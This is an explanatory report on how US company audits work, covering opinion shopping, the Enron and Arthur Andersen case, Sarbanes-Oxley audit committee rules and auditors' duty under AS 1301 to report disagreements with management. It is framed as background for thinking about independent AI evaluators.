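# Auditor reporting to audit committees and disclosure of auditor disagreements, and their use for AI evaluators

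## How company audits work and why auditors depended on management

A company audit is an examination of a company's accounts by an outside accounting firm. In the United States, a company listed on a stock exchange must publish audited accounts so that investors don't have to rely only on the executives' word. For decades, those same executives in effect chose the auditor, paid it and could replace it. Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets and company disclosure, have tried to reduce the risks of this arrangement. The auditor now answers to a committee of independent directors and must tell them about its disagreements with the executives. A company that changes auditors must disclose such disagreements in a public filing.

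AI developers also have outside examiners. These AI evaluators test a developer's models or assess its safety practices, mostly under contracts they negotiate with the developer. Accountants and regulators have long argued about what deters a company from ignoring or dismissing an independent examiner, and these contracts raise the same question for AI.

### What an audit is

A company's management (the executives who run it) prepares its financial statements, such as the balance sheet and income statement. The auditor examines them and gives an opinion. According to the SEC's *All About Auditors* (2002), a guide for investors, the auditor first studies the company's internal controls (the routines that keep errors and theft out of the books) and then inspects records, observes, asks questions and seeks confirmations. For example, the auditor may watch workers count the goods in a warehouse,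 or write to customers to check that they owe what the company has recorded. The auditor checks the accounts against standards called generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) and looks for material misstatements, meaning those large or important enough to matter to a reasonable investor.

Investors rely on the result of a company's audit, and so do banks that lend to the company and businesses that trade with it. Hardly any of them could check the books themselves.

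The board of directors supervises management. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), its usual duties include choosing and paying the senior executives, overseeing the financial statements and evaluating the outside auditor, all in the interest of the shareholders. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, oversees the auditors. It sets the standards for audits of public companies, inspects audit firms and disciplines those that break the rules. More than 1,600 firms around the world had registered with it by November 2025, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025) on inspections. The SEC must approve the PCAOB's standards. It most recently did so on November 2, 2026, when it approved amendments to a standard on audit firms' quality control, according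 to Bramwell's *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (2026).

### The four opinions

An audit ends in a written report with one of four results. Management wants an unqualified opinion, which states without reservation that the financial statements present the company's position fairly under GAAP. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* is the standard for the other three.

One of the PCAOB's sample reports concerns a company that has left certain lease obligations off its balance sheet. If the auditor finds the rest of the accounts sound, it gives a qualified opinion, saying that the statements are fair except for the leases. The auditor has to explain the objection in a separate paragraph and, where practicable, state how much property, debt and earnings would change if the company accounted for the leases properly. A qualified opinion must contain the word "except"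 or "exception". Auditors may not use "subject to", which the PCAOB considers too weak.

An auditor gives an adverse opinion when the accounts as a whole are not fair. The auditor chooses between a qualified and an adverse opinion based on the size of the problem, how many items in the accounts it affects and how much those items matter to that particular business. In a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor states that it gives no opinion, typically because it could not gather enough evidence. If the company has significantly restricted what the auditor may examine, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim, so management cannot count on getting a milder report by withholding records.

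### Why a company needs an unqualified opinion

The PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025) on the purpose of audits notes that federal law has required listed companies to disclose audited financial reports for more than ninety years. The SEC generally does not accept accounts with anything less than an unqualified opinion as meeting this requirement, so management usually cannot just file a bad opinion with the accounts and carry on.

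Under the SEC staff's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), an adverse opinion, a disclaimer, or a qualified opinion does not satisfy the rules. A qualified opinion fails whether the auditor objected to the accounting or could not finish the work. An annual report (Form 10-K) with any of these opinions is substantially deficient and counts as late. A company that files late can lose the use of Form S-3, a short form for selling new securities to the public, and Form S-8, which companies use to issue shares to employees. The staff may accept a qualified opinion in rare instances, but the company must get a waiver before filing.

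The staff have a separate reason for each kind of qualification. If the auditor could not carry out all the necessary procedures, the staff conclude that the audit required by law has not taken place. The SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins* contains the same reasoning. If the accounts depart from GAAP, the staff presume that they are inaccurate or misleading, even if a footnote discloses the departure. In *Accounting Series Release No. 115* (1970), the SEC was already objecting to companies that tried to register securities with seriously qualified opinions.

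Auditors can still give some warnings in a company's filings. They can report substantial doubt that the company will survive, and the SEC will accept the filing if the company prominently describes its difficulties and has a viable plan for the next twelve months. In a separate report, they can give an adverse opinion on a larger company's internal controls. In May 2026 the SEC proposed dropping the internal controls report for most listed companies (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards*, 2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its current form, says it would exempt about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC had analysed. Companies would still have their accounts audited, but many would file two years of audited statements instead of three, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework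 and Reform Registered Offerings*.

Any comparison with AI evaluators has to start from this filing rule. If an auditor refuses to sign, the company has no valid annual report, whether or not investors read the auditor's reasons or agree with them. Management therefore has to obtain the auditor's opinion even if it does not respect the auditor's judgment.

As a result, auditors and management do most of their arguing before anything is published. Rietberg (1988), in *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*, observed that companies publish very few qualified opinions, and thought it reasonable to assume that the two sides usually keep negotiating until the auditor feels able to sign. That is probably right, but it makes published opinions hard to interpret. An unqualified opinion might follow a dispute in which management corrected the accounts or one in which the auditor gave in, and the reader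 sees the same text either way.

### Who pays the auditor

Rietberg, a lawyer writing when Congress and the SEC were looking into the matter, called it ironic that the company under audit selects and pays its auditor. The company could replace the auditor at any time, for almost any reason or none. At a House hearing in 1985, a congressman asked the SEC's chairman how anyone could expect independence from auditors who were "hired, fired and paid by the corporate managers".

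Many managers hold shares or share options in the company, and a qualified opinion tends to push the share price down, so they have a financial reason to avoid one. The auditor wants next year's fee. If the auditor gives way to management, neither loses anything at that moment. The loss falls on people who have no part in the negotiation, such as an investor who pays too much for the shares or a bank that lends on figures it would otherwise have doubted. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that an auditor owes its ultimate allegiance to these people, namely the company's creditors and shareholders and the investing public.

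Audit firms also have a reason to resist pressure from management, because clients pay for their credibility and a firm that signs off on anything will eventually lose it. How well this works depends on who inside the firm makes the decision. The firm may have hundreds of clients and a reputation to protect, but the career of the partner in charge of one large account may depend on keeping it. Representative John Dingell, who presided over the 1985 hearings, raised this problem when he asked how auditors could stay independent if their personal success depended on attracting clients and revenue.

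A company can pressure its auditor without dismissing it. Outsiders can see a dismissal and ask why it happened, but if a threat of dismissal works, the auditor signs and keeps the client, and there is no departure to ask about. Rietberg pointed out that nobody even needs to make a threat, because an auditor may feel pressure simply from knowing that other firms would sign. Rietberg suspected that the documented cases were "the tip of the iceberg". Nobody could measure the rest, then or now, because successful pressure produces an audit that looks ordinary. A rule that applies only when an auditor leaves can affect threats only indirectly, by making them harder to carry out.

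### Opinion shopping

Opinion shopping is the practice of seeking an auditor who will accept an accounting treatment that the company's present auditor rejects. In a hypothetical example from Rietberg, a manufacturer's research department invents a promising technology that will take years of spending before it earns anything. Management does not want those costs in the company's accounts, so it sets up a subsidiary to do the research and sells the subsidiary's shares to outside investors. The manufacturer still funds the subsidiary, with loans that it can convert into shares, and dominates its board.

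The auditors object that this changes the form but not the substance, and that the subsidiary's figures belong in the parent company's accounts. Management asks a second firm, which is willing to accept separate accounts. The first firm still refuses, and warns that it will qualify its opinion if the company goes ahead. Since a qualified opinion is useless to the company, management replaces the first firm with the second.

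The example shows a weakness in the filing rule, which requires the company to get an unqualified opinion but lets it get one from any qualified firm. The rule gives force to an auditor's refusal, but it also gives management a strong reason to find an auditor who will not refuse. For a refusal to hold, replacing the auditor has to be difficult or embarrassing, and the SEC used public disclosure for that purpose from the 1970s on.

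Most companies change auditors for reasons other than opinion shopping. Rietberg thought the most common reason was a cheaper bid, and others include personality clashes and wanting a fresh view. But a company that is shopping for an opinion can give any of these reasons too, so neither Rietberg nor the SEC could reliably estimate how common opinion shopping was.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The law changed because of Enron, an energy company and the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, which went bankrupt on December 2, 2001. Enron had kept billions of dollars of business off its books, partly through deals with investment funds run by its own chief financial officer. It did not change auditors until it was too late to matter. Thousands of employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings, and shareholders' investments collapsed in value.

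Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also did the company's internal auditing and sold it consulting services. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, some $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' figures. Part of the consulting was advice on structures that the auditors then had to judge. In 1979, according to an SEC chronology, John McCloy, who chaired the accounting profession's Public Oversight Board, had already warned about the growth of such side business.

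At a meeting in February 2001, Andersen staff discussed their concerns about the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer but decided to keep Enron as a client. They estimated that fees could reach $100 million a year and thought they could manage the risks, according to documents obtained by House investigators and reported by Fox News (2015). The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from overseeing the Enron work. Companies had to announce a change of audit firm but not a change of partner, so investors were not told that Bass had been removed.

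Enron's directors told the Subcommittee that they had not heard about Andersen's concerns either. Enron already had an audit committee, a group of directors who oversaw its financial reporting and its auditor. The committee gave Andersen regular chances to speak without management present, but Andersen never used them to pass on its many concerns. None of the committee members the Subcommittee interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, told a senator that he had not known an auditor to admit being too close to management, and that such auditors "would not last very long".

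The Subcommittee found that Enron's directors knew about much of what was wrong, though they had every reason to plead ignorance. Andersen had reason to stay silent both because it feared losing fees and because it had helped design the deals, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. In the autumn of 2001, weeks before Enron collapsed, Andersen concluded that accounting it had advocated violated GAAP, and the correction reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

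Andersen did not survive either. Its staff had destroyed documents as an SEC investigation approached, and a jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice in 2002. Three years later, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had not required proof that Andersen's people knew they were doing wrong. By then the firm was already defunct, as the Las Vegas Sun's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen Conviction* (2005) noted. Andersen suffered the full loss of reputation that should keep auditors honest, but only after the investors had lost their money.

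Committees of both houses of Congress held hearings that covered the auditing failures. In July 2002 the Subcommittee recommended barring auditors from consulting for the companies they audit and giving audit committees the power to hire and fire auditors. The same month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB and moved the power to appoint, pay and oversee a listed company's auditor from management to the audit committee.

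## How Sarbanes-Oxley put auditors under the audit committee

Audit committees existed long before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Enron had one, and the SEC had recommended them since 1940, when it investigated the audits of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company whose accounts listed nonexistent goods and customer debts. But before the Act, management usually chose the auditor, and the committee reviewed the auditor's work. Researchers have spent two decades studying how far the Act moved that choice to the committee in practice.

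### Audit committees before 2002

In 1972 the SEC recommended that companies set up audit committees of outside directors, and in 1974 and 1978 it adopted rules on what companies had to disclose about these committees. The stock exchanges had more leverage, because a company has to accept an exchange's listing rules to have its shares traded there. The exchanges began to require audit committees in the 1970s, largely with the SEC's encouragement, according to the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), which explains the rule it adopted after Sarbanes-Oxley. The New York Stock Exchange did so in 1977.

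In 1998 the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then owned the Nasdaq market, set up a panel to study how well audit committees worked. This Blue Ribbon Committee made ten recommendations in February 1999, and the exchanges rewrote their listing rules by the end of the year. The SEC's notice of the New York proposal shows that the exchange replaced almost all of its old section on audit committees. The new rules called for at least three members, independent of management and able to read financial statements. Each committee also needed a written charter stating that the auditor was ultimately accountable to the board and the committee, and that both had ultimate authority to choose and replace the auditor. Auditors had therefore formally stopped answering to management two years before Enron collapsed.

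However, the 36 auditors whom Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed in 1999 and 2000 saw management as the main driver of how a company governed itself. They often found audit committees passive and ritualistic, and met them only two or three times a year. The three professors followed up on these interviews in *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010).

Gaps in the 1999 rules may help to explain this. The rules gave authority over the auditor to the board and the committee together, and executives often sit on the board. Several exchanges also let a company appoint a committee member who failed the independence test in exceptional circumstances. The rules also did not stop management from controlling the money for the audit.

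### How the law reaches a listed company

Section 301 of the Act added section 10A(m) to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal law on share trading. Congress regulated companies indirectly, by requiring the SEC to make the exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee fell short of certain standards. The SEC did this by adopting Rule 10A-3 in April 2003, after receiving more than 185 comments. Most listed companies had to comply by October 31, 2004, at the latest. The exchanges may add stricter requirements but cannot drop any of the rule's.

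The rule applies through listing, so it does not cover a company without listed securities, even one that files public reports with the SEC. A listed company cannot avoid the rule by not setting up an audit committee, because the Act then treats the whole board as the committee and every director must be independent.

### Who may sit on the committee

Every member of the audit committee must be a director of the company. A member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company or its subsidiaries, except pay for serving on the board and its committees. A member also may not be an affiliated person, which broadly means someone who controls the company or works for whoever controls it.

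The fee ban also covers indirect payments. eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* treats a fee to a member's spouse, or to a child who shares the member's home, as a fee to the member. It does the same for a fee to a law firm, investment bank, consultancy or accounting firm where the member is a partner or an executive. A partner in a law firm that advises the company therefore cannot sit on its audit committee, even if other partners do all the work.

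Company advisers and several banking groups asked the SEC to allow small payments. The SEC refused, because Congress had banned "any" such fee. It added that if a payment was trivial, the company could easily buy the service from someone else.

The test for control is looser. A director who is not an executive and holds no more than 10% of any class of the company's voting shares is presumed not to control the company. The SEC stressed that a larger holding does not automatically disqualify a director, because the test depends on whether the holder can direct the company's management and policies.

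Many ties to the company pass both tests. The rule doesn't limit directors' fees, and it allows a member whose bank lends the company money. It covers only current relationships, so a member could have left an executive job at the company the day before joining the committee. The SEC left such cases to the exchanges and expected them to write stricter rules.

Rule 10A-3 would have prohibited some of Enron's financial ties to its audit committee members but not others. In 2000 Enron paid one member, John Wakeham, $72,000 for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Under the rule, Wakeham would have had to give up either the fee or the seat. Enron had also donated to the cancer hospital whose president, John Mendelsohn, sat on the committee, but the federal rule does not cover gifts of that kind.

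### Responsibility for the auditor

Rule 10A-3 makes the audit committee "directly responsible" for the appointment, compensation, retention and oversight of the auditor, and requires the auditor to report directly to the committee. This oversight includes "resolution of disagreements between management and the auditor regarding financial reporting".

The SEC reasoned that an auditor who sees management as its employer, with the power to hire, fire and set pay, may not have the right incentive to raise concerns. If the audit committee holds those powers instead, the auditor's interests should move closer to those of the shareholders. The committee can therefore appoint and dismiss the auditor, and has the final say over its fees and terms. Where shareholders vote on the choice of auditor, any recommendation to them must come from the committee.

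The clause on disagreements sets no procedure or deadline and does not require management to bring a dispute to the committee, though auditors have separate duties to report disagreements. Some audit firms asked the SEC to specify which oversight tasks would stay with management. The SEC declined and let each committee decide how closely to be involved.

That was reasonable given how much companies vary in size, but it left committees a lot of discretion. A committee can apparently let the finance department run the search for an auditor, draw up the shortlist and recommend a winner, and still satisfy the rule by making the appointment itself. Likewise, when management and the auditor disagree, the committee may hear both sides and decide, or it may wait for them to present an agreed solution.

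### Complaints, advisers and money

An audit committee can't do much with its powers if it hears only what management tells it, so the rule requires it to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing from anyone, and a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. The SEC reasoned that management may have little incentive to report its own questionable practices and that employees may fear reprisals. Several hotline vendors and some investors wanted the SEC to prescribe a particular system. It did not, and a method that suits a multinational would make little sense for a company with a handful of staff.

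The committee may also hire its own lawyers and other advisers, including accounting experts. This matters most when management's specialists and the auditor disagree on a technical question, because directors who meet a few times a year would otherwise have to choose between them without expert help.

Finally, the company must pay the auditor, the committee's advisers and the committee's ordinary administrative costs, in amounts the committee considers appropriate. Without this requirement, the committee's power to hire advisers would depend on management's goodwill. The SEC reasoned that the committee and its advisers might be less willing to take up disagreements if management could withhold payment. Most of those who commented on a spending cap opposed one, and the SEC set none. Earlier reforms had neglected funding more than any of the rule's other four requirements.

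### Delisting and the exemptions

If a company breaks the rule, the exchange must stop listing its securities, but must first give the company a chance to fix the problem. The company must notify the exchange promptly once an executive officer learns of a material breach. If a committee member stops being independent for reasons outside their reasonable control, the exchange may let them stay until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever comes first.

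Delisting would hurt the shareholders the rule is meant to protect, so an exchange has good reason to prefer to let the company fix the violation. The penalty also suits some requirements better than others. An exchange can find out whether a committee member's law firm advises the company, but it would find it much harder to prove that a committee that formally appointed the auditor had merely approved the finance chief's choice.

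The SEC made its main exception for companies going public. Before a company first sells shares to the public, its board often consists of insiders and venture capital investors, and independent directors may not want to join until the sale is certain. The SEC first proposed to exempt one committee member from the independence requirement for 90 days. After most commenters called this too strict, it instead required one independent member at the time of listing, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year.

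Foreign companies have several exemptions. They may rely on a separate board of auditors if their home country's law provides for one, management does not elect its members and no executive sits on it. A non-executive employee may serve on the committee where the law or a labour agreement gives workers a seat. If home-country law leaves the choice of auditor to a court or a government body, the committee takes part only as far as that law allows.

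The rule also exempts many subsidiaries of listed companies and issuers of asset-backed securities, which are typically pools of loans with no real management. Small companies got more time to comply but no exemption. The SEC said it would not grant waivers case by case. A company that uses one of the main exemptions has to disclose this and assess whether it harms the committee's independence.

### Limits on the auditor's ties to the company

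More than half of what Enron paid Andersen in 2000 was for consulting, and management decided who got that work, so having the audit committee hire the auditor would not have made Andersen independent of Enron. Section 201 of the Act bars an audit firm from doing many other kinds of work for a company it audits, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, internal auditing, management functions and legal services. Section 202 requires the audit committee to approve the audit and any other permitted service, such as tax advice, in advance. Services that nobody recognised as separate from the audit at the outset are exempt from advance approval if they total no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year. The committee must still approve them before the audit ends.

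Section 203 requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the work to rotate off the audit after five years in a row, though the firm itself can stay indefinitely. Under the cooling-off period in Section 206, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the year before the audit began.

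Section 303 forbids officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. When the SEC wrote the rule implementing it in 2003, its examples of possible violations included threatening to cancel the audit firm's contracts and trying to get a partner removed for objecting to the company's accounting. The second example is close to what happened to Carl Bass, whom Andersen took off the Enron work at Enron's request. But only the SEC can bring civil cases under section 303, and it needs evidence, which an auditor who gave in to a threat is unlikely to volunteer.

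Auditors themselves face penalties for breaking most of these rules. Deloitte's *Reports Under Section 10A* reproduces Rule 10A-2, which makes it unlawful for an auditor to violate the SEC's requirements on cooling-off, banned services, partner rotation and committee approval.

### Who chooses the auditor in practice

In the 2005 speech *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Post-Enron Environment*, a PCAOB board member said the Act's most concrete effects came from the new relationship between companies, their auditors and their audit committees.

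In 2006 Cohen and colleagues interviewed 30 audit managers and partners from three of the four largest audit firms. The interviewees now met audit committees more than six times a year on average. They described the committees as far more active, knowledgeable and powerful than before, and said they faced aggressive questioning. But they still saw management as "the driving force" in hiring and firing auditors, although audit firms acknowledged the committee's legal authority in their engagement letters. Some thought chief executives had become more involved since the Act, because the executives had realised how much an audit firm could affect their business.

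Directors' deference to management probably explains much of this. Management works with the auditors every day, while the committee sees them every couple of months, so a director who wants to know whether a firm does good work will ask the chief financial officer.

Directors described their own work more favorably. For *The Effectiveness of SOX Regulation* (2013), Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed 22 experienced directors of American companies. The directors thought the Act had improved the audit committee's monitoring, and credited its requirements on financial expertise and internal controls. Yet they too said management was actively involved in starting and running the process of choosing an auditor.

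Executives still seem to influence the choice of auditor. The American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited* summarises recent interviews with 21 Big 4 partners, who averaged 26.8 years of experience. The partners rated today's audit committees as more diligent, independent and technically capable than earlier ones, and often spoke informally with the committee's chair between meetings. But they also thought that the chief executive or chief financial officer often had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing the auditor.

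The samples are small and include only people who agreed to talk, and the auditors came from the largest firms, whose clients are mostly large companies. The interviewees reported their impressions of influence, which can be wrong. Still, auditors gave much the same answer in both rounds after the Act, and directors, who had reason to stress their own authority, did not really contradict them.

*How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?* (Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues, 2013) followed one company from the inside as it put its audit out to tender when its audit partner was due to rotate. The law gave the choice of auditor to the audit committee, but the competing firms courted management, trying to stand out by showing how responsive and committed they would be to it. The committee delegated the decision to management, and the company changed firms. The company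 might not have held a tender without the requirement to rotate partners, so a rule meant to keep auditors independent of management gave management an opportunity to choose a new one.

Hoang, who co-wrote the study, later wrote that the company's management gave great weight to cultural fit and to being treated as a priority client. In a separate experiment, Hoang and Sanaz Aghazadeh asked auditors with about three years' experience to judge a client's arguments on when to record revenue. Some knew the client would fill in a satisfaction survey at the end of the audit. These auditors were more aware that the client was trying to persuade them, but were reluctant to press for better evidence. Audit firms hand out such surveys themselves, so this can happen even when the audit committee is strong.

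*Auditor Independence* (2024), a law review article, recounts an audit tender that led to SEC charges. In August 2021 the SEC charged Ernst & Young, three of its partners and the former chief accounting officer of a public company with misconduct over auditor independence. The company's audit committee was formally in charge of the tender, but the accounting officer helped the partners compete for the audit by passing them confidential information about rival bids and the committee's deliberations.

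Most management involvement is nothing like that, and some of it is hard to avoid. In Tapestry Networks' *The audit tender process* (2024), chairs of European audit committees said that the committee has authority over the tender but uses management to write the request for proposals, draft the criteria for judging bids, and supply the data that the firms need. Both groups meet the bidders, and the committee then recommends two firms to the full board. This makes sensible use of people who know the company's accounts, but whoever drafts the criteria has a lot of influence over the result, even if someone else scores the bids.

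Committees and managers want somewhat different things from an auditor, so it matters more who runs the selection process. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) asked audit committee members to choose repeatedly between hypothetical auditors, each better in some respects and worse in others, and inferred from the choices what the members valued. Accuracy came first, closely followed by good communication with the auditor. Experience, quality controls and the firm's record in regulatory inspections mattered less. In the tender that Fiolleau and Hoang observed, management looked for responsiveness and fit, which suggests that committees would often choose differently if they really made the decision. The comparison is loose, since people answering hypothetical questions are under no pressure to please a finance chief.

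Tenders are also rare. In most years the committee decides whether to keep the present auditor, based on how it judges the auditor's work. Fiolleau, Pomeroy and McCracken (2022) found that the usual evaluation mostly measures how well the audit partner reaches agreement with management. An auditor who has fought management and won could therefore be rated lower than one who never objected. Some committees have begun to use questionnaires that cover the whole audit team. These sometimes produce unexpected findings and lead the audit firm to change the resources it assigns to the job.

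Archival research is consistent with this. Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux, Lennox and Mauler (2015) found that executives' past ties to audit firms still helped predict which firm a company would choose after the Act. An executive with such a tie may also know the firm's work and rate it highly, so the pattern alone does not prove that anyone was looking for a lenient auditor.

### Who settles disagreements

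Audit committees have been slower to get involved in disputes between auditors and management than to take an interest in the audit generally. About half of the auditors interviewed in 2006 said that discussions with the committee did not help resolve these disputes. The two sides usually reached a settlement before bringing it to the committee. Many committees seemed to prefer this, and saw their role as overseeing the process rather than hearing both sides and deciding.

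The directors in the 2013 study differed on how far the committee should go, which Cohen, Hayes and colleagues attributed to different readings of the law. The relevant provision is only a few words in brackets, so different readings are to be expected. The 21 partners in the latest interviews said they typically resolved contentious accounting issues with management before the issues reached the committee.

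Management and the auditor decide which of their disputes are too small for the audit committee, and both may have reasons to keep a serious one quiet. Management may not want to explain an aggressive accounting treatment to the directors, and the audit partner may not want to embarrass a finance chief who will have a say in next year's appointment. But bringing every dispute to the committee would leave it time for nothing else. Auditors and accountants disagree about details all the time, and most of these disagreements end when somebody produces another document or looks up a standard.

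Even when an issue reaches the audit committee, the committee does not always favour openness. Auditors must now describe critical audit matters, the especially difficult or subjective parts of an audit, in their published reports. According to the American Accounting Association, this has led to more discussion between auditors and committees, but also to tension when committees press for narrower wording to protect sensitive information. A committee of independent directors is still part of the company and may share its reluctance to publish some information.

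### Effects on dismissals and fraud

If committees had real power, we would expect them to protect auditors who deliver bad news. Researchers have tested this with going-concern reports, in which the auditor warns of substantial doubt that the company will survive. Management has a motive to get rid of an auditor who gives this warning.

Carcello and Neal (2003) used data from before the Act and found that companies were less likely to dismiss their auditors after a new going-concern report if the audit committee was more independent. Dismissal was also less likely if committee members had more expertise in governance, and more likely if they held a lot of the company's shares. So the theory behind section 301 had some support by the time the SEC wrote its rule. But companies chose their own committees in those years, and a company that wanted independent directors may have treated its auditor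 better anyway.

*Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* later looked for similar effects and did not find them. The committee's accounting expertise had no significant link to whether the auditor gave a going-concern report, or to whether the company dismissed the auditor afterwards. This could mean that committees no longer made a difference. It could also mean that the Act had left little difference between committees to measure, because comparing listed companies can't show the effect of independence if all their committees are independent.

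After the scandals, Congress and the exchanges changed the rules on corporate governance. *The effect of governance reforms on financial reporting fraud* compares companies that had to change because of these reforms with companies that already complied. Fraud fell significantly at companies that had to appoint more independent directors to the whole board. Requiring a fully independent audit committee had a weaker effect, and the ban on most non-audit services did not reduce fraud.

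The result for non-audit services fits what the law professor Roberta Romano argued at the time. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she reviewed the existing research and concluded that it gave Congress little reason to expect better audits from either the ban or the mandate for independent committees. The later comparison supports Romano more on the ban than on the committees. It provides less evidence about the transfer of hiring power, because that requirement applied to listed companies whether or not they already had independent committees, which left no obvious comparison group. The figures also exclude undetected fraud.

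### Real power or ratification

The evidence suggests that committees gained knowledge and standing, while management kept most of its influence over the choice of auditor. Even so, a committee that usually ratifies management's choice can refuse a bad one, and a finance chief who knows this may not propose a firm that the committee would find embarrassing. But the SEC had justified the rule by what auditors believe about who employs them, and by that standard the interviews are discouraging. If partners with 25 years of experience think the finance chief often decides whether they keep the client, the incentive that worried the SEC in 2003 is still there.

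How much management's influence over hiring affects auditors' work is less certain. *Auditor Hiring Control (2023)* reports experiments with highly experienced auditors and preparers of accounts. Both groups saw management as more powerful when it controlled the hiring. Surprisingly, the auditors who saw management as more powerful were also more willing to challenge it, perhaps because they trusted its figures less. Experiments leave out the fee and the years of working together, so these don't show that management control does no harm, but influence over hiring does not automatically weaken an audit.

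Disputes that are settled in private are the hardest to study. Suppose a finance chief wants to record revenue from a contract this year and the auditor thinks it belongs in the next. After arguing, they agree to split the amount and tell the committee about the agreed treatment. Perhaps the finance chief compromised because the auditor could have taken the matter to independent directors with their own advisers and budget. In that case the Act worked, even though the committee did nothing. Or perhaps the auditor compromised because the contract for next year's audit was coming up. The published opinion is the same either way, and the committee's minutes might be too. Interviews can reveal that such settlements are common, but an audit partner who gave way too easily has little reason to admit it to a researcher, and may well remember the compromise as reasonable.

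## What auditors must tell the audit committee, including disagreements

American auditors must tell the audit committee about significant disagreements with management, including those already settled, because the committee can't judge a private settlement between the auditor and the finance chief if it doesn't know about it. The current version of this duty is in the PCAOB's *AS 1301*, a standard on what auditors must discuss with audit committees. The standard binds only auditors, because the PCAOB has no authority over the committees.

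### From a membership rule to AS 1301

The duty began as a condition of membership in a professional body. In 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants set up a section for firms that audited SEC-registered companies. Firms in the section had to report some disagreements with management to the client's audit committee or board. The rule covered only disputes that would have led to a qualified opinion if unresolved. For most of the 1980s, a firm could avoid the rule by not joining the section.

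In 1988 the institute's Statement on Auditing Standards 61 (SAS 61) broadened auditors' duty to report. It required auditors of SEC-registered companies to report disagreements that could be significant to the accounts, even if they had been resolved. But SAS 61 described communication with the committee as "incidental" to the audit and let auditors wait until after they had issued their report, according to FM magazine's *New US auditing standard deems effective communication “integral”* (2012). A committee might therefore hear about a dispute only after investors had the accounts.

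Section 204 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put part of this reporting into federal law, and the SEC implemented it through Rule 2-07. FindLaw's *Communication with audit committees* reproduces the rule. Before the company files the audit report with the SEC, the auditor must tell the committee about:

- all critical accounting policies, meaning those that matter most to the company's results and depend most on difficult judgments
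- the alternative treatments within GAAP that the auditor has discussed with management for material items, what each would lead to, and which one the auditor prefers
- other material written communications with management, such as a list of errors that management has not corrected

Rule 2-07 doesn't mention disagreements. If management and the auditor favour different permitted treatments, the committee will learn this from the auditor's stated preference. But in the most serious disputes, the auditor often thinks that GAAP does not permit management's treatment. Such a treatment is not an alternative "within" GAAP, so the rule may cover the dispute only if somebody wrote a letter or memo about it. The auditing standard has to cover disputes the rule doesn't cover.

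The PCAOB kept SAS 61 as an interim standard until August 2012, when it adopted Auditing Standard 16. It had concluded from discussions with committee members that what auditors told them varied in scope, content and quality, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *PCAOB Adopts Standard on Auditor Communications with Audit Committees*. *PCAOB Adopts Auditing Standard No. 16, Communications with Audit Committees* (2012) reported that James Doty, the PCAOB's chairman, who had advised boards as a lawyer, recalled that many committees had later wondered "why didn't the auditors tell us about this?"

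For large companies, the new standard mostly required what good auditors already did. A partner at the audit firm BDO told FM magazine that practice had moved beyond the old standard years before. George Muñoz, who chaired Marriott International's audit committee, agreed that many auditors and committees already communicated well, but thought the rule was useful for companies where they didn't.

The SEC approved the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 16* on December 17, 2012, in its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standard No. 16* (2012). The PCAOB later renumbered the standard AS 1301, but the wording of its paragraph on disagreements has not changed.

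The PCAOB does not seem to be planning changes to AS 1301. Its *All Oversight Updates* (2026), which covers June to November 10, 2026, lists an amendment to its quality control standard and proposed changes to a standard on letters for underwriters, but nothing on AS 1301. The CAQ (2026), which represents audit firms, listed topics the PCAOB was considering for future work. These included fraud, critical audit matters and auditor independence, but not communication with audit committees.

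### What counts as a disagreement

Paragraph .22 of AS 1301 requires the auditor to tell the committee about any disagreements with management, "whether or not satisfactorily resolved", that could be significant to the company's financial statements or the auditor's report. The PCAOB gave examples when it sent the standard to the SEC for approval, which appear in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standard No. 16* (2012). The auditor and management might disagree about how accounting principles apply to a particular transaction, the basis for an estimate, the scope of the audit, the company's disclosures or the wording of the auditor's report.

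The auditor must report a disagreement if the matter could be significant, even if the auditor doesn't conclude that the dispute would have changed its opinion. This threshold is fairly low, and lower than the one for the public filing that a company makes when its auditor leaves. The auditor also has to consider disagreements together. Suppose it argues with management about six small estimates, and in each case management has chosen the figure that raises profit. The auditor may have to report all six, even if none of them matters alone.

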